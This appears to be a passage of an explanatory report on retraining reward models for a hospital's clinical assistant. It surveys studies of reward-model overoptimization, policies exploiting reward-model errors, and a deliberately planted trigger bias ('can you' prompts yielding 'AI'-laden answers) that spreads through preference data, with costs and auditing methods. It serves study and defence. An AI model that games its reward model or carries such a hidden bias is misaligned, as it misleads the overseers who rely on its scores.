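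The earlier example, where a score is the sum of quality and an equal amount of noise, shows why a second reward model is useful here. Responses that the first model scored 2 points above the mean were only 1 point above it in quality. If a second model has the same amount of noise, independent of the first model's, its scores for those responses also average 1 point above the mean. The average gap between the two models' scores is how much noise raised the first model's scores.

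The second model is less useful as a check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose half of the noise variance is common to both, for example because both overrate long answers. The second model then scores the chosen responses 1.5 points above average when their quality is only 1 point above, so it reveals half of the first model's overestimate, and it would reveal none if all the noise were common. A useful second reward model for the hospital would therefore come from a different developer, be based on different preference data, and not be used in training the language model.

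Some faults don't come from the reward model. Emoji use in Meta's chatbot rose sharply around versions 11 and 12. When Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model in an experiment, the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. An assistant that trains on old ward notes could pick up their abbreviations in the same way, even if every reward model agreed on the scores.

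During training, the hospital could score a sample of letters from each checkpoint with both reward models. If scores from the developer's model keep rising while scores from the other model fall, at least one of the models has stopped tracking quality. Clinicians can find out which by comparing letters from before and after the scores diverged, without knowing which are which.

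## Whether retraining the reward model ends the problem

If the clinicians find that the later letters are worse, the hospital could use iterated RLHF, retraining the reward model on new labels whenever the problem returns. This method restored the accuracy of Meta's reward model on each new batch. But each retrained reward model has errors of its own, and further training then pushes the policy to exploit them.

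### Four rounds with a small language model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a Pythia policy with 410 million parameters over four rounds, changing it only through reinforcement learning. In each round, the policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs in place of people. The researchers then trained a reward model with 70 million parameters and ran 6,000 steps of PPO against it. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

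In the first round, the gold score rose and then collapsed, falling below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. In the fourth round, policies restarted from the same point each round kept a positive gold score even past that divergence. Retraining therefore helped, but most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every setting.

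The researchers varied three choices, starting with which preference pairs to train on. Pooling the pairs from all rounds gave the best gold scores, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round, the pool was four times as large as the latest batch. A sample from all rounds the size of one batch did only slightly better than the latest batch alone, so the advantage of pooling probably came mostly from having more pairs.

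The second choice was which reward function to optimize. Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, or averaging their weights, did about as well as using the newest one. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did almost as well as pooling the data.

The third choice, where the policy starts each round, matters most for the hospital. Restarting from the original supervised model was the most robust option. Policies that continued from the previous round's result overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even though each round had a newly trained reward model. Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise,

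new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous result,

which averages the two sets of weights. It improved steadily, but it couldn't rescue the runs that had overoptimized badly.

The hospital has no equally good place to restart. Going back to the original policy would lose the clinical fine-tuning. The hospital could realign the original policy and then repeat the fine-tuning, but that would change the policy after the last labels were collected, and the reward model would be stale again. It could instead save a copy of the modified policy and return to it each round. This would keep the clinical skill and discard any mistakes the policy learned from the latest reward model, but it would keep any faults the modified policy already had.

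Wolf and colleagues' experiments were small, and the gold model applied one standard throughout, whereas human labellers disagree. The researchers also explain why more rounds of retraining may not end the problem. A reward model is "performatively stable" if optimizing a policy against it, and then retraining it on the results, produces the same reward model. A theorem guarantees that repeated retraining steadily approaches a stable reward model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. PPO generally doesn't meet that condition.

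### The feedback loop between policy and reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader because its outputs become the reward model's training data. Write ω for the policy's parameters, θ for the reward model's, and θ*(ω) for the reward model that best fits labels on the outputs of policy ω. Let J(ω, θ) be the policy's average score minus the KL penalty. A policy that took the whole loop into account would maximize J(ω, θ*(ω)), whose gradient has two parts:

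∂J/∂ω + (∂J/∂θ) · (dθ*/dω).

Ordinary RLHF uses only the first part, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second part, the "parameter-steering" term, measures how a change in the policy alters the next reward model and therefore the policy's future scores. Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving out this term can cause "alignment collapse", in which the policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Retraining corrects some of those scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other overrated outputs.

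Computing the missing term exactly is impractical for a large model, so they approximate it by asking how training on a response would change that response's own score. If the reward model learns true quality U(y) by minimizing squared error, the approximation is

correction = −(r(y) − U(y)) · s(y),

where s(y) is the squared length of the score's gradient with respect to θ, a measure of how easily training moves the score. Their method, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), trains the policy on r(y) plus γ times the correction. Suppose one letter scores 0.9 but has a true quality of 0.5, and another scores 0.6 but has a true quality of 0.7. If γ · s is 0.8 for both, the corrected scores are 0.58 and 0.68, and the better letter comes out ahead.

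If γ · s were 1, the corrected score would equal the true quality, which nobody knows. The practical version of FPO therefore estimates the correction from the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered a letter's score, this version lowers it a little further.

The approximation also seems safer than the exact term. The exact term favours any output that would raise the policy's average score after retraining, even if the increase is unwarranted. A policy that maximized the exact term might learn to produce data that inflate its future scores. The approximation counts only how retraining on a response changes that response's own score, which accurate labels push towards the correct value.

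In the main simulation, the policy's output was a point in a ten-dimensional space, and true quality had a single narrow peak. The reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the latest 50 samples. Over 4,000 rounds, the policy approached the peak and then drifted away under ordinary training, but reached it under FPO, which used the true quality. Two simpler changes also worked without FPO, as widening the layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse and training on all past samples brought the policy close to the peak. Increasing the number of stored samples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help.

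They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt and learned from the one with the highest corrected or uncorrected score. Another language model compared how the trained policies answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Compared with ordinary iterated training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
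|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO using the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| FPO using successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |

The 63% result is weak evidence for FPO because that version queried the source of the true preferences about every candidate answer, while ordinary training used it only for labels. That source was also a frozen copy of the original Llama model, which rated each answer by the probability it assigned to the text. The correction may therefore have kept the policy close to its original behaviour, much as a KL penalty would. The 55% result is a fairer test of the method, but the advantage is small and comes from one training run.

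The simulation's simpler remedies, using a reward model large enough for the task and keeping the old pairs when adding new ones, are more useful to the hospital than FPO. The feedback loop begins only with realignment, so it doesn't affect the hospital's first batch of labels.

### When better answers carry an unwanted bias

However, preference labels record which response is better but not why. If the better responses in the first batch share an unwanted feature, a reward model trained on those labels learns to reward that feature too.

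In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to have this fault. When a prompt contained "can you", the policy wrote helpful answers full of the word "AI" about half the time, and poor or harmful answers without the word otherwise. The policy answered 5,120 prompts four times each, GPT-4.1 ranked the answers, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair. Only the preferred answer had the bias toward "AI" in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected answer had it in 0.12%.

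When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. Twenty people who judged 1,000 sets of answers produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. But the reward model that Hahm and colleagues trained on GPT-4.1's labels scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of otherwise similar pairs. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised the share of biased answers from 19% to 100%.

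They then tried iterated RLHF for five rounds. After each round they took the best policy so far, had it answer 2,560 new prompts four times each, and had GPT-4.1 rank the answers. They added the new pairs to the old ones, retrained the reward model, and restarted training from the initial policy. In rounds two and three the bias grew about as fast as in round one. It grew more slowly in round four and much more slowly in round five, but by then the quality of the answers was also improving more slowly.

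Multiplying the published percentages by the number of pairs shows what the reward model was learning from.

| Pairs in the training data | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner is biased | 2,110 | 2,302 | 2,593 |
| Only the loser is biased | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both are biased | 160 | 5,088 | 9,910 |
| Neither is biased | 2,844 | 2,844 | 2,851 |

Four rounds of new labels added almost no evidence that the bias was unwanted, and nearly 500 more pairs that seemed to favour it. The new data weakened the bias without correcting it, because in most new pairs both answers showed it and the reward model had to learn from other differences between them.

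Restarting each round from the initial policy was the most robust choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, but it couldn't remove the bias because the bias came from that policy. The hospital would have the same problem if it restarted from the modified policy.

A bias of this kind could enter by accident. Suppose one department writes careful notes and always refers patients to a particular private clinic, while another writes hurried notes and doesn't refer patients there. After the assistant is fine-tuned on both sets of notes, its best letters tend to include the referral. Clinicians who pick the better letter then reward the referral without meaning to. Whoever retrains the reward model may know nothing about the notes.

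Keeping the old reward model doesn't fully prevent the bias from growing. Hahm and colleagues ran best-of-16 sampling with four independent reward models that all tended to score the word "AI" lower in otherwise similar answers. The bias still grew, because the biased answers were better overall. Retraining adds another risk, because the new reward model can spread the bias to other language models. When the researchers used their biased preference data to train two other language models that lacked the fault, the share of biased answers rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

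The experiment exaggerates the danger in one respect, because the researchers deliberately made the unbiased answers bad. But the bias also grew, from 11% to 33% under best-of-16 sampling, when the biased answers were only slightly better. It didn't grow when biased and unbiased answers were about equally good. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training produces this link between quality and bias.

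### Mixing in old pairs and auditing the labels

A developer who retrains can mix old pairs with new ones and check the labels for bias. Mixing reduced overoptimization in the other two studies, but it offers less protection here, because old pairs that contain no referrals can't teach the reward model that referrals are unwanted. Hahm and colleagues mixed biased pairs into an ordinary preference dataset and found that 5% was enough to amplify the bias about as much as the fully biased dataset did. If 41% of the hospital's new pairs had a biased winner and an unbiased loser, as in their experiment, such pairs would reach 5% of the mixture once new pairs made up about 12% of it.

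Checking the labels is difficult. Hahm and colleagues' own detector flags prompts whose answers fall into two distinct groups with different scores. More than half of the prompts it flagged were false alarms, and it missed 44% of the prompts that did trigger the bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also describes how reward models can exaggerate a slight bias in the human labels. An auditor who finds a small imbalance in the labels should therefore test the reward model as well.

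Some hidden traits can be detected in preference data even when the individual pairs look innocent. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers selected 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs to encourage either flattery or misaligned behaviour, although pairs of this kind appear unrelated to those traits. From the selected pairs, their method, SALVE, derived a written instruction that reflected the trait. This supports auditing preference data, though the researchers had chosen these pairs to carry a strong signal.

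Labels from an AI judge may need different checks. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a language model write sequences of numbers and a second copy, instructed to love a certain animal such as cats, label them. Training on the labels shifted the first copy's stated preference towards that animal, and a second round sometimes strengthened the effect. Nobody could find the preference by reading the numbers. However, the setting favoured the effect because the judge and the policy were the same model and the labels came from the judge's internal probabilities.

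If the hospital already suspects a particular bias, it can run a much simpler test by removing the referral from a good letter and checking which version the reward model scores higher. Clinicians can also label such pairs, which would supply the evidence missing from Hahm and colleagues' five rounds. To find features to test, the hospital could look for phrases that the modified policy uses much more often than the original did.

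### The cost of new labels

Estimates of the price of a human label vary widely. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per label, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with fewer than 20 trained annotators producing 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. A clinician's label costs $5, at three minutes a pair and an assumed $100 an hour.

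| | Pairs to label | Clinicians' time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old reward model and test it | 400 | 20 hours | $2,000 |
| Retrain once on 3,000 pairs, then test | 3,400 | 170 hours | $17,000 |
| Four rounds of 1,000 pairs, with a test after each | 5,600 | 280 hours | $28,000 |

The 3,000 pairs come from GRAM's result on summaries, and the 1,000 per round from Wolf and colleagues. Discharge letters may need more. Keeping the old reward model also takes work, since someone must test it again whenever the hospital changes the assistant. Computing was a smaller obstacle for Wolf and colleagues, whose four rounds took about 35 hours in total on one GPU, but their models were tiny.

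AI labels are far cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues paid one to two cents per pair, including the cost of generating the responses, so 3,000 pairs would cost at most about $60. They trained policies on human-labelled and AI-labelled pairs, using supervised fine-tuning and DPO. On general helpfulness, a few hundred dollars' worth of AI-labelled pairs gave most of the possible improvement. Human-labelled pairs became competitive only at $13,000, and on summarization they never matched the AI-labelled pairs. The study tested policies rather than reward models, and another AI model judged the policies, so the results don't show that an AI judge's labels would match clinicians' preferences.

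Training on a very small batch can make a model's summaries worse. One Qwen model's summaries won 41% of comparisons with reference summaries before training, but only 20% after training on 230 human pairs. The model needed about 6,000 pairs to recover.

A developer can also retrain the reward model without buying labels, by having it label the policy's new outputs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) tested a lightweight version that updates only the reward model's final layer. This method improved only slightly on ordinary reinforcement learning, mainly because the labels came from the reward model's own scores.
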